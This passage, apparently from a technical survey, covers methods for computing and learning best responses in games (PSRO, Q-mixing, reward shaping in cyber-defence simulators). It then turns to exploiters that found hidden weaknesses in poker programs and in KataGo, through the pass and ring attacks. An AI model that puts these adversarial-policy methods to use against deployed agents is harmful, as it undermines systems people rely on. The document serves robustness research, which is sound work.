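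The exploitability in this bound counts only deviations to policies already in the final pools, and the theorem assumes exact payoffs. If the attacker's pool never includes an attack on gate 3, the bound can hold even though the defence loses 3 to an attack there. The theorem does not cover learned responses, which Wang and colleagues test only by experiment.

### Oracles with a proved ratio

*Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) shows that an approximate oracle is enough to get an approximately optimal defence in problems with a proven bound on how far an approximate method can fall short.

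Translated into a security game, the attacker has a list of $m$ attacks and the defender has an oracle with ratio $\alpha$. Given any mixture of attacks, the oracle returns a defence whose expected loss is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest possible loss against that mixture. The algorithm starts with equal weights on the attacks. In each round the oracle responds to the current weights, and the weight of every attack then grows exponentially with the damage it would have done so far. After $T$ rounds the defender plays one of the $T$ responses at random, each with equal probability. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

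$$\max_{i} \; U_A(\bar p, i) \;\le\; \alpha v + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{T}}$$

where $\bar p$ is that uniform mixture and $i$ runs over the attacks.

The proof compares two averages. The rule for updating the weights has a known property: over $T$ rounds, the damage done by the changing mixture of attacks comes within the square-root term of the damage that the best single attack would have done. And in each round, the oracle's response loses at most $\alpha v$, because $v$ is the most that any mixture of attacks can force out of a defender who responds optimally. So the best single attack averages at most $\alpha v$ plus the square-root term over the $T$ responses, and that average is its expected payoff against $\bar p$. (Chen and colleagues state the bound relative to the best single defence, which is never lower than $v$. The same steps give the sharper version.)

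For the three gates, an oracle with a ratio of 1.1 guarantees a loss of at most 2.88 after 10,000 rounds, against the optimum of 2.55. Most of the difference comes from the ratio, since the square-root term contributes only 0.07.

Unlike in the double oracle result, the oracle's error counts in every round here, because the final defence is an average of all the responses and the algorithm does not check it at the end. For an oracle with additive errors, the average of those errors replaces the ratio. The attacker's side is exact, as it was in capture the flag, because the algorithm computes the damage of every attack on the list in every round. That is feasible for a list of image distortions, one of the paper's applications, but there are too many attack plans in a simulated network.

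Some approximate attackers are guaranteed to achieve a fixed fraction of the best response's damage. Suppose an intruder may infect $k$ machines, and each extra machine adds less damage the more machines are already infected. Finding the best set exactly is intractable in general, but a greedy method that keeps adding the most damaging remaining machine always achieves at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the maximum damage. This also holds against a defender who randomises, because a weighted average of such damage functions has the same diminishing returns. The greedy attack's damage therefore gives both a lower and an upper bound on the best attack's damage. If the greedy attack does 2 units of damage to a defence, the best attack does between 2 and about 3.16.

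Neural networks have no such conversion. Chen and colleagues use network training as the oracle in their image experiments, but they write that "we have no guarantees on its performance" and assume a ratio $\alpha$ so that the theorem applies.

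## How a response to a fixed opponent mixture is learned

Neural network training comes with no such guarantee, but the other player's mixture stays fixed while one player learns, so the learner faces an ordinary environment with unchanging odds.

### One player against an unchanging environment

When the defender of a network is the learner, the result of each of its actions also depends on the attacker. If the attacker is learning too, an action that worked earlier may stop working, and the defender's estimates keep going out of date. Fixing the attacker's mixture removes this problem because the attacker's choices become one more source of randomness in the simulator.

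In the simplest case, the attacker's choice depends only on the current state $s$. Let $q(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the attacker takes action $b$ there. A defender who takes action $d$ then moves to state $s'$ with probability

$$P_q(s' \mid s, d) = \sum_b q(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, d, b)$$

and the expected reward $r_q(s,d)$ is an average of the same kind. The defender now has a single-player problem. Its solution uses Q-values, where $Q(s,d)$ is the total future reward the defender can expect after taking action $d$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible from then on:

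$$Q(s,d) = r_q(s,d) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_q(s' \mid s,d)\, \max_{d'} Q(s',d')$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes early rewards count slightly more than late ones. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the true Q-values, and a defender who always takes the action with the highest Q-value plays a best response. This calculation, called value iteration, needs a table of every state. A simulated network has too many states for that, so reinforcement learning estimates the values, or the policy itself, from play.

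### The training loop

*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, by Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), spells out the loop that PSRO runs for each player in each round:

1. Draw one opponent policy from the mixture.
2. Play an episode against it. The opponent keeps that policy until the episode ends.
3. Adjust the learner's network using the recorded observations, actions and rewards. Some algorithms also do this during the episode.
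4. Repeat until the budget of simulator steps runs out.

The policy then joins the pool without any test of whether it is a best response, and someone has to guess the training budget before the run begins. Smith and colleagues point out that a training configuration may work against one opponent mixture and fail against another that comes up later. They sampled 300 configurations per game and kept two, the one that did best against single opponents and the one that did best against an even mixture.

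A fixed training budget also leaves fewer episodes per opponent policy as the pool grows. With 10,000 episodes per response, a policy with a weight of 1% in the mixture appears in only about 100.

### Learning values and learning actions

The deep Q-network (DQN) is the standard value-based method. A neural network maps the learner's observation to an estimated Q-value for each action. After each move, training shifts the estimate for the chosen action toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, $r + \gamma \max_{d'} Q(s',d')$. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to gather data on actions it currently rates low. Because the opponent mixture is fixed, old episodes remain valid training data, so DQN stores and reuses them.

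The maximum in that formula makes DQN overestimate action values. Suppose three actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The largest estimate is +1 unless all three are −1, so on average it is 0.75. The error then feeds into the estimates for earlier states. Double DQN, which Smith and colleagues use, reduces the overestimation by picking the next action with one set of network weights and valuing it with another.

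Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. If things went better than expected after an action, training makes that action more likely. The expectation comes from a second network, the value network, which estimates how well the policy does on average from each state. Methods that train the policy and value network together are called actor-critic methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method often used for cyber defence, limits how far the probabilities can move in one update, so that a few lucky episodes cannot change the policy drastically. PPO discards its episodes after each update, because they came from an older version of the policy, so it generally needs more simulation than DQN.

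Some actions are quantities, such as how hard to steer, so a network can't list a value for each one. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) instead trains a critic to estimate the Q-value of any given action and an actor to output the action with the highest estimate. If the critic wrongly assigns a high value to an untried action, the actor moves toward that action. Listing values also becomes impractical when a player acts on many devices at once, so CyGym searches over combined device actions instead.

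### The hidden opponent

The formula for $P_q$ assumes that the attacker's next action depends only on the current state. Drawing a whole policy at the start of the episode breaks that assumption, since the attacker's early moves reveal which policy was drawn.

Suppose an attacker goes left at all ten steps or right at all ten steps, with equal probability. Before each step, the defender guesses the direction and scores a point if the guess is right, then sees the move. A defender with no memory scores 5 points on average. A defender with memory can guess at the first step and then repeat the move it saw, for an expected score of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 points. No policy can do better, because the defender has no information about the direction before the first step.

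Averaging the two attacker policies state by state, as the formula does, gives an attacker that goes left with probability one half at every step, independently of its earlier moves. Every defender scores 5 against this attacker, with or without memory. The rules "repeat the last move" and "guess the opposite of the last move" therefore score the same in training, but against the real mixture the first scores 9.5 and the second 0.5.

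Averaging does work if it takes account of the history $h$, meaning everything the defender has seen and done so far. Let $q_k$ be the weight of attacker policy $a_k$ in the mixture. Then

$$q(b \mid h) = \frac{\sum_k q_k \Pr(h \mid a_k)\, a_k(b \mid h)}{\sum_k q_k \Pr(h \mid a_k)}$$

where $\Pr(h \mid a_k)$ is the probability of that history if the attacker is playing $a_k$. In the example, the probability of "left" is one half before the first step and either 1 or 0 after it. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, by Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), makes the same point in a footnote: the opponent's identity is a hidden variable, and a single-player problem without hidden variables results only if the state carries the whole history. In practice, the learner needs either a network with memory or a record of past observations as part of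 its input.

The same problem affects the evaluation of a defence. Suppose the defender draws one of two completely predictable patrols each night. An attacker without memory would do no better against this defence than against a patrol that turns at random, and would score 5 when 9.5 was available.

Memory makes the better response possible but does not guarantee that training finds it. In *Strategic Knowledge Transfer*, Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2023) trained a network with memory on a grid game in which two players collect rock, paper and scissors items and then play a round weighted by what they hold. Each player sees only a small area around itself. The opponent came from an even mixture of three policies, each favouring one item. The network's return was at best just over half of what separate responses to each opponent earned. This comparison overstates the shortfall from the true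 best response to the mixture, because each separate response was matched to its opponent from the start. But the opponent could usually be identified during play, since a separate network trained to do so was right about nine times in ten by the end of an episode.

### Starting from earlier work

Training every response from scratch takes a lot of computation and repeats much of the work, because most of the opponent's pool is the same from one round to the next. The survey by Bighashdel and colleagues describes several kinds of warm start. Deep cognitive hierarchies and Pipeline PSRO train the responses for several rounds in parallel, each against a mixture of the policies below it, so a response is already partly trained when its turn comes. NeuPL uses one shared network for all the policies, so skills learned for one carry over to the others.

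A warm-started learner also keeps behaviour from its earlier training. An attacker that starts with a well-trained attack on gate 2 and tries small variations may never test gate 3, so a warm start is a poor choice for the final check on a defence.

### Reusing values learned against single opponents

Another saving is to learn a response to each opponent policy separately and combine the results when the mixture changes. Combining the policies themselves can fail. Here is a game from Smith and colleagues' 2023 paper, with the learner's payoffs:

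| | Opponent policy 1 | Opponent policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | −10 |
| Action B | −10 | 10 |
| Action C | 1 | 1 |

The best response to policy 1 is A and the best response to policy 2 is B. Against an even mixture of the two policies, A and B are both worth 0 and C is worth 1, so the best response is C, which neither of the separate responses ever plays. The Q-values contain the information needed to find C, because a learner trained against policy 1 also estimates C's value.

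Q-mixing averages those values, with weights $w_k(h)$ for how likely each opponent is:

$$Q(h,d \mid q) = \sum_k w_k(h)\, Q(h,d \mid a_k)$$

Smith and colleagues prove that this is exactly right in a game with a single move. In longer games, the choice of weights affects the score. In the left-or-right example, keeping the weights at one half makes both guesses look equally good at every step, and the defender scores 5. Updating the weights after the first move raises the score to 9.5.

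Even with updated weights, Q-mixing doesn't account for the value of finding out who the opponent is. Smith and colleagues give an example in which the learner must match an opponent who plays L or R with equal odds. Matching gives a reward of 1, and the learner can first give up 0.03 to see the opponent's choice. The best response is to look, for a total of 0.97. But a learner trained against L alone already knows the opponent's choice, as does one trained against R, so each values looking at 0.97 and not looking at 1. Averaging those values also favours not looking, which then earns 0.5. Q-mixing would similarly undervalue looking for an intruder who should spend a few moves probing to learn which defence is running.

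In the rock-paper-scissors grid game, where a player gives up little to identify its opponent, Q-mixing beat the network trained directly on the mixture, given the same total amount of simulation. But its specialists had seen mostly different situations. Each had stored 100,000 moves containing about 20,000 distinct observations, and any two had fewer than 500 of those in common. So in most situations, at most one of the three specialists had relevant experience. Weighting the specialists with the opponent-identifying network helped, partly because it gave little weight to those with no experience of the situation.

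Smith and colleagues (2021) built Q-mixing into PSRO. In each round, their Mixed-Oracles method trains only against the opponent's newest policy and builds the response to the mixture from stored Q-values. In a game where two players harvest apples that regrow more slowly when few are left, it used a quarter of the simulation that PSRO did and ended with about 30% less regret, the gain available from deviating. The paper measured regret against the policies each run had found plus a fixed set of held-out policies, so its regret figures are lower bounds. In Leduc poker, the method matched PSRO with far less simulation.

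Their other method, Mixed-Opponents, averages the Q-values of the opponent's policies to form a single new opponent and trains against that, so the learned response may not be a best response to the mixture. In their rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent mixes rock and paper equally, and the merged opponent plays scissors, which has a fairly high Q-value under both policies. The learned response is rock, which is a useful addition to the pool, but against the actual mixture rock loses 0.5 on average while paper wins 0.5. A response trained this way can speed up PSRO, but its payoff would be a misleading measure of how exploitable the mixture is.

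### One set of episodes for both players

PSRO normally simulates separate episodes for each player's training. Joint experience best response (Bighashdel et al., 2026) instead records one set of episodes in which all players follow their current mixtures, and computes every player's response from that set. In a two-player game, this halves the number of training episodes.

The learner can then no longer try things out. If the attacker's current mixture never visits gate 3, the recording contains nothing about gate 3, and more computation will not reveal that the gate is open. The method stayed close to PSRO in tiny Kuhn poker, where the mixtures reach every situation, but in Leduc poker it stopped improving at a clearly higher exploitability.

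The paper tries several fixes. A conservative version departs from the current mixture only where the recording has enough examples, which prevents unexpectedly bad responses but also prevents most discoveries of better ones. A second version adds random actions with probability $\delta$ while recording. A third, called targeted exploration, follows the partly trained new response with probability $\delta$, so that the extra data comes from promising lines of play. A hybrid returns to ordinary separate training every tenth or thirtieth round.

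Over 100 rounds of Leduc poker, with 10,000 episodes per response, targeted exploration came close to PSRO's accuracy using 1 million training episodes instead of 2 million. Adding separate training every tenth round closed the remaining gap with about 100,000 more episodes. Each result is an average over three runs. In three games with continuous movement, exploitability cannot be computed exactly, so it was estimated by training three new responders per player for 100,000 episodes each and keeping the best. By that estimate, targeted exploration and PSRO were about equal.

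The method has weaker support from theory than from experiments. If every response is within $\varepsilon$ of the best against the perturbed mixtures, the theorem guarantees that the final pair is an equilibrium to within $\varepsilon + 2R\delta$, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. Targeted exploration worked best at $\delta = 0.5$, which makes the second term equal to $R$. No deviation can gain more than $R$, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that setting.

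The proof also treats a probability $\delta$ of exploring at each step as if it changed only a fraction $\delta$ of the opponent's play overall. With $\delta = 0.1$ and ten steps, the opponent explores at least once in about 65% of episodes. A plan that works only if the opponent never explores would therefore look worse in the recording than it really is, by more than the theorem allows.

### Hints that leave the best response unchanged

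Some learners need help because rewards are rare. Suppose an attacker receives a reward of 10 for taking over a machine five steps inside a network and nothing for anything else. Random exploration almost never reaches that machine, so the learner rarely gets a reward to learn from.

Giving the attacker a reward of 1 for each machine captured can change its best response. If the defender keeps restoring the first machine, the attacker can retake it every second step and collect 50 over a 100-step episode, while going straight to the target earns 15. The best response to the new reward is then to keep retaking the first machine, which is useless in the original game.

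Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, for instance the number of machines the attacker holds, and adds to each step's reward the change in that number:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

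If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every episode, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state does not depend on the learner's policy, so every policy's expected payoff shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The bonuses cancel in every episode, whichever opponent policy came up, so the best response to any mixture is unchanged. In the example (ignoring the discount), capturing a machine gives $+1$ and losing it again gives $-1$, so the loop gains nothing.

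Setting $\Phi$ to zero at the end is easy to forget when episodes stop after a fixed number of steps. If it isn't set to zero, the learner gets extra reward for finishing in a state with a high $\Phi$, whether or not the game rewards that.

### Engineered rewards in cyber defence

Most simulators for training network defenders use hand-made rewards that are not potential-based. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, by Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), tests how this affects the trained defenders. In Yawning Titan, one of its two simulators, the network is a chain of machines, and a scripted attacker enters at a fixed machine and attacks on 90% of steps, always successfully. The defender can scan, restore a machine or place a decoy. Since the attacker's script never changes, each training run is an attempt at a best response to a single fixed policy.

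To compare defenders trained on different rewards, Bates and colleagues score them all by the number of compromised machines, taking the higher of the count during the step and the count at its end. The usual evaluation counts only the machines compromised at the end of the step, so it misses those that the attacker takes and the defender restores within the same step. The table gives the average scores on a chain of 50 machines, where lower is better, with 25 PPO runs per cell. The best possible scores are 0.90 when the attacker moves first and 0 when the defender does.

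| Reward at each step | Attacker first: score | Optimal runs | Defender first: score | Optimal runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 0.90 | 25 | 1.36 | 23 |
| Same, and −1 if all are | 0.90 | 25 | 0.81 | 24 |
| −1 only if all are compromised | 22.84 | 0 | 24.33 | 0 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 12.53 | 0 | 8.42 | 0 |
| Same, with costs for actions | 10.05 | 0 | 6.71 | 0 |

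When the attacker moves first, the penalty of −1 per compromised machine and the +1 reward have the same best response, which is to restore the entry machine at every step. This ends every step with nothing compromised, the best possible result under either reward. All 25 runs with the +1 reward found this response, but none of the 25 with the penalty did (2 of 25 did without the decoy action). A reward can therefore make the best response harder to learn without changing it.

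Whether the reward is positive or negative does not explain the difference. On a chain of ten machines, Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from the +1 reward, so the defender got 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. With a fixed order of moves, the results were as good or better. But a reward of +1 for each uncompromised machine did about as badly as the penalty per machine.

In the second simulator, a faster version of the 13-host CAGE 2 network, the gap was small. The average score (lower is better) was 1.29 with the +1 reward and 1.41 with the simulator's engineered reward. In the worst 5% of evaluation episodes, the engineered reward did better, 2.02 against 3.11. Defenders trained on the +1 reward let the attacker disrupt the key operational server more often (0.28 times per episode against 0.03), but allowed far fewer takeovers with full privileges on the enterprise machines the attacker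 passes through to reach it (1.31 against 21.80). Which defender is better depends on what the network's owner stands to lose, and a count of compromised machines doesn't reflect this because it weights all machines equally.

The advice to use simple rewards probably does not apply to training attackers. Bates and colleagues suggest that their +1 reward works partly because every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the defender collects reward from the first step. An attacker starts as far as possible from its goal, which makes it more like the defender that was punished only when every machine was compromised. That defender got almost no signal from its reward once it was competent, and it performed worst of all.

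### How a run falls short

Too little exploration is the easiest failure to quantify. Suppose an attack requires five particular actions in a row from the start of an episode, with ten actions to choose from at each step. A player choosing uniformly at random finds it on average once in 100,000 episodes. In 50,000 episodes, the chance of finding it at least once is about 39%, and one success may not be enough to learn from. Reward shaping helps if the designer already suspects that such an attack exists.

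A learner can also explore widely and still settle on a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. For example, an attacker facing the uniform guard can settle for gate 2 after trying gate 1 only on nights when the guard happened to be there. In a longer attack, the first step toward a better plan may lower the attacker's reward before later steps raise it, and a method that follows immediate improvement will abandon that plan.

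If the critic underestimates a good action, the learner stops trying it, and if it overestimates a bad one, the learner is led to choose it. Overestimates could also make the attacker's reported gain exceed the true exploitability if researchers used the critic's estimate instead of playing new episodes.

Stopping training early is hard to distinguish from any of these. Bates and colleagues gave each 50-machine run 2.5 million steps so that training would converge, but the average defender trained with the penalty per machine still ended more than eleven machines short of the optimum when the attacker moved first. More steps might have helped, or those runs might have been permanently stuck.

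The simplest remedy is to repeat the run, but it can take many repeats. In the same experiments, with the +1 reward, no decoys and the defender moving first, only 2 of 25 runs on the 50-machine chain were optimal. If the true success rate is 8%, three runs have a 22% chance of including an optimal one, and 36 runs are needed for a 95% chance. When the order of moves was random and decoys were available, the best of 25 runs scored 0.94 and the average was 26.98.

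Repeated runs of the same algorithm may share a weakness. Averaged over all the Yawning Titan settings with decoys, DQN scored 1.12 with its best reward and PPO scored 2.00. On the CAGE network the order reversed, with DQN at 1.48 and PPO at 1.29. Neither algorithm is safer in general, so it makes sense to train several kinds of responder and keep the one that gains most.

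## Poker and Go: learned exploiters tested against known answers

Training several exploiters and keeping the best one raises the measured gain, but the result doesn't show how much gain remains unfound. To measure that, researchers need a game whose exact best response they can compute. They can do this for some versions of poker, but Go is far too large. Go's strongest programs looked unbeatable until researchers trained an opponent that beat one of them almost every time, which gives some idea of what earlier tests had missed.

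### Exact and local best responses in poker

Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand, and the small blind is half its size. In a two-player game, the players alternate between them, so a player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb per hand.

Two-player limit hold'em, whose rules fix the size of every bet, has about 10^14 decision points. In 2011, Johanson, Waugh, Bowling and Zinkevich showed how to compute an exact best response in a game of that size, and Timbers and colleagues later used their values to check a learned exploiter. In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet, which raises the number of decision points to about 10^160, too many for an exact computation.

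For no-limit poker, Lisý and Bowling introduced local best response (LBR), which gives a lower bound on a program's exploitability. It uses the program's policy to calculate how likely each hidden hand is, given the bets so far. At each turn it estimates the value of a few possible bets, assuming both players will only check and call for the rest of the hand, and plays the one with the highest value. It requires no training and very little code.

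LBR found large weaknesses in programs with excellent match records. Timbers and colleagues note that it can exploit a surprising number of winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which programs play one another. Its results against Slumbot, a strong no-limit program, depended heavily on which bets it could use:

| Bets available to LBR | Restriction in the first two betting rounds | LBR's winnings (mbb per hand) |
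|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | None | 522 |
| 56 bet sizes | None | 763 |
| 56 bet sizes | Check or call only | 3,763 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | Check or call only | 4,020 |

Slumbot lost 4,020 mbb a hand, more than five times what it would have lost by folding every time. Ordinary matches against other programs would have given no hint of this.

The middle two rows show how far LBR can be from a best response. With 56 bet sizes and no restriction, LBR won 763. It could have checked and called through the first two rounds, so a true best response would have won at least 3,763. LBR assumes that nobody bets again, which probably makes early bets look better than they are. In another experiment that Timbers and colleagues cite, LBR lost 867 mbb a hand with one set of bets and won 46 with another, against the same opponent. Two-player poker is symmetric once the players take turns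 in each seat, so a best response never loses on average, and the loss comes only from LBR's weak search.

### How ISMCTS-BR works

Timbers and colleagues replaced LBR's poker-specific assumption with a neural network that learns the value of each position. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by simulating many continuations. At each of its turns, the exploiter does the following:

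1. Use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each hidden hand is, given the opponent's policy and the play so far.
2. Draw one hidden hand from those probabilities and simulate play from the current position.
3. On the exploiter's simulated turns, choose an action by weighing its average result so far, the network's recommendation and how rarely the search has tried it. On the opponent's turns, draw an action from the opponent's real policy.
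4. On reaching a new position, take the network's estimate of its value, or the actual payoff if the game is over. Update the averages for every position along the way.
5. After several hundred simulations, play an action according to how often the search chose it.

Training then adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the final result, which makes the next search better informed.

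This method differs from self-play programs because it simulates the opponent in step 3, while their search assumes an opponent that plays as they do. Step 1 fixes a flaw in an older search method, which drew hidden hands with the wrong probabilities and so did not converge to a best response even with unlimited simulations. The exploiter also can't use the opponent's actual hand in its search, because it would then learn to play as if it could see the cards.

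### How close it came

The table gives the exploiter's winnings as a share of what an exact best response would win. One opponent plays at random, and the other plays an approximate equilibrium that is still somewhat exploitable after ten iterations of CFR+, a standard algorithm for solving poker games. Scotland Yard is a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive across a map. Timbers and colleagues drew four maps small enough to solve.

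| Game | Against random play | Against ten iterations of CFR+ |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 98% | not reported |
| Goofspiel with 4, 5 and 6 cards | 97%, 95%, 97% | 99.9%, 95.7%, 99.5% |
| Scotland Yard, four small maps | 96% to 99% | 94.9% to 99.9% |
| Limit hold'em | 90% | not reported |

These are good results, but the opponents were all fairly easy to exploit. Timbers and colleagues point out that as exploitability approaches zero, small absolute errors become large percentages. An exploiter that falls 0.05 short of the maximum gain has found 95% of it if the maximum is 1, but only about 17% if the maximum is 0.06. A defence near equilibrium leaves similarly little to gain, so the percentages in the table offer little guidance there.

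The share of the weakness found also depends on the implementation. Against the player who always calls, the 2022 version of the method found 97%, up from 69% for the 2020 version.

Slumbot was a harder test. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mbb a hand from a reconstruction of the program, which may differ somewhat from the original. That was well above LBR's unrestricted results but less than a third of the 4,020 that LBR won with its early betting restricted. Each ISMCTS-BR experiment used about 130 specialised AI chips, but the method still missed most of a weakness that LBR, a short hand-written program, had already found.

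Where an exact best response can be computed, a learned exploiter is useful only for showing how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, the exact best response took 30 microseconds and the learned one took 150 seconds. A player who always folds and a player produced by seven iterations of CFR+ have nearly the same exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the exploiter needed much more training to beat the second.

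### AlphaZero in chess and Go

Timbers and colleagues also trained exploiters against their own versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself and chooses moves by tree search. In Go, they compared two versions whose value networks learned differently. The weaker version won only 23% of its games against the stronger one but seemed harder to exploit, since ISMCTS-BR won about 20% of games against it and about 40% against the stronger version.

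They then trained the exploiter on a curriculum, starting against an AlphaZero that ran one simulation per move and raising the number in stages to 800. The exploiter's win rate rose to around 90%. A later paper describes the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations. Either way, the earlier estimates of 20% and 40% were far too low, so the gap between them is weak evidence about which version is easier to exploit.

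The 2020 chess experiments show the same problem without the later correction. The exploiter beat an AlphaZero agent from early in training but found no way to beat later ones, and repeated runs gave similar results. The fully trained agent was far from perfect, since it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the exploiter never won a game against the later agents, so it had nothing to learn from.

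### Beating KataGo

The clearest case of a hidden weakness in a strong agent is KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their attacker could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. It started from random weights and trained on games against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with older, weaker versions and working up to the newest. It learned only from its own moves, and during search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

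Training the first attacker took 20.4 days on a single graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while a few of the attacker's doomed stones stood in KataGo's territory. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, that territory doesn't count. Human players would remove the doomed stones and give KataGo the win, so one could dismiss this as a quirk of the rules. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar scoring exploit against AlphaZero in 2020.

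Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. Anyone who tested the patch only against that attacker would have concluded that the patch worked.

A new attacker, trained against the patched program, exploits a much more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Training it took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A visit is one position that KataGo's search examines before choosing a move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

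| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The attacker is a weak Go player that human amateurs can beat. KataGo's network typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. By then the public, including professionals, had been using KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

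### What the defences achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits.

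Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. Another alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The last replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network. They trained new attackers against each defence.

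| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. Training that attacker took 6% of the victim's compute. The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research from the institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack wins 27% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searches 65,536 visits.

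Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, but none of the defences they tried withstood a newly trained attack. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. They also cite a concurrent study by Wu and colleagues, in which a network combining both designs was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable.

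### Training several exploiters

The nine-round experiment also shows why one exploiter is not enough to test a defender. An attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained separately won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Someone with only that attacker would have judged the defender nearly safe at 4,096 visits, yet the ninth-round attacker won 42% even at 65,536 visits. The ninth-round attacker also beat the defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8, which had looked fairly robust against the attackers trained to beat them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those attackers had got stuck in local optima.

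Researchers working on other games often train more than one exploiter. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) studies agents for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest, in a version without negotiation. It reports two exploiters for each agent, one that uses only a few samples and the best one found. Against the few-sample exploiters, two of the agents trained by reinforcement learning were less exploitable than an agent trained by supervised learning, but this ranking was less clear against the best exploiters.

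*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) compares two ways of training an exploiter for a two-player version of the game. One treats the victim as a black box and starts with no knowledge of it. The other starts from the victim's own networks and continues training them with a modified rule, so that they converge to a best response instead of an equilibrium. Starting from the victim's networks avoids the problem seen in chess, where the exploiter never wins a game. But the exploiter may also inherit the victim's errors, and one that misjudges ring positions just as KataGo does is unlikely to set one up. Training exploiters both ways helps guard against both problems.

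*Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) gives the most explicit recent procedure for estimating how much one agent could gain by deviating, in games with up to 10,000 identical agents. Li and colleagues train three responses with different starting weights and different methods. Two use policy gradients (PPO and the older, simpler REINFORCE), and the third picks whichever action a learned critic rates highest. They report the largest gain of the three, which they call a lower bound even though PPO and the critic-based method each reached at least 94% of REINFORCE's value in every game.

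Changing only one part of the exploiter is a weaker check. *Beyond Reasoning* tested an exploiter with hidden layers four times as large against its Liar's Poker agent, and it scored no higher than the smaller one. Network size is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck, but both exploiters used the same learning algorithm and could have shared its weaknesses in exploration.

### Exact answers in larger games

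Both KataGo papers suggest population methods such as PSRO as a possible route to more robust agents, but nobody can test this exactly in Go. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) provides fast code that computes exact exploitability in five games, each with between 6 and 27 million situations that players can tell apart. Leduc poker, on which most earlier papers relied, has 936. The five games are Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game of connecting opposite sides of a board) in which players cannot see each other's moves.

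With the opponent's policy fixed, the code calculates the payoff of each of the exploiter's possible lines of play. It then works backwards from the end of the game and picks the best action in every situation. The full table of payoffs is too large to store, so the code generates pieces of it as needed. One calculation takes 30 to 90 seconds.

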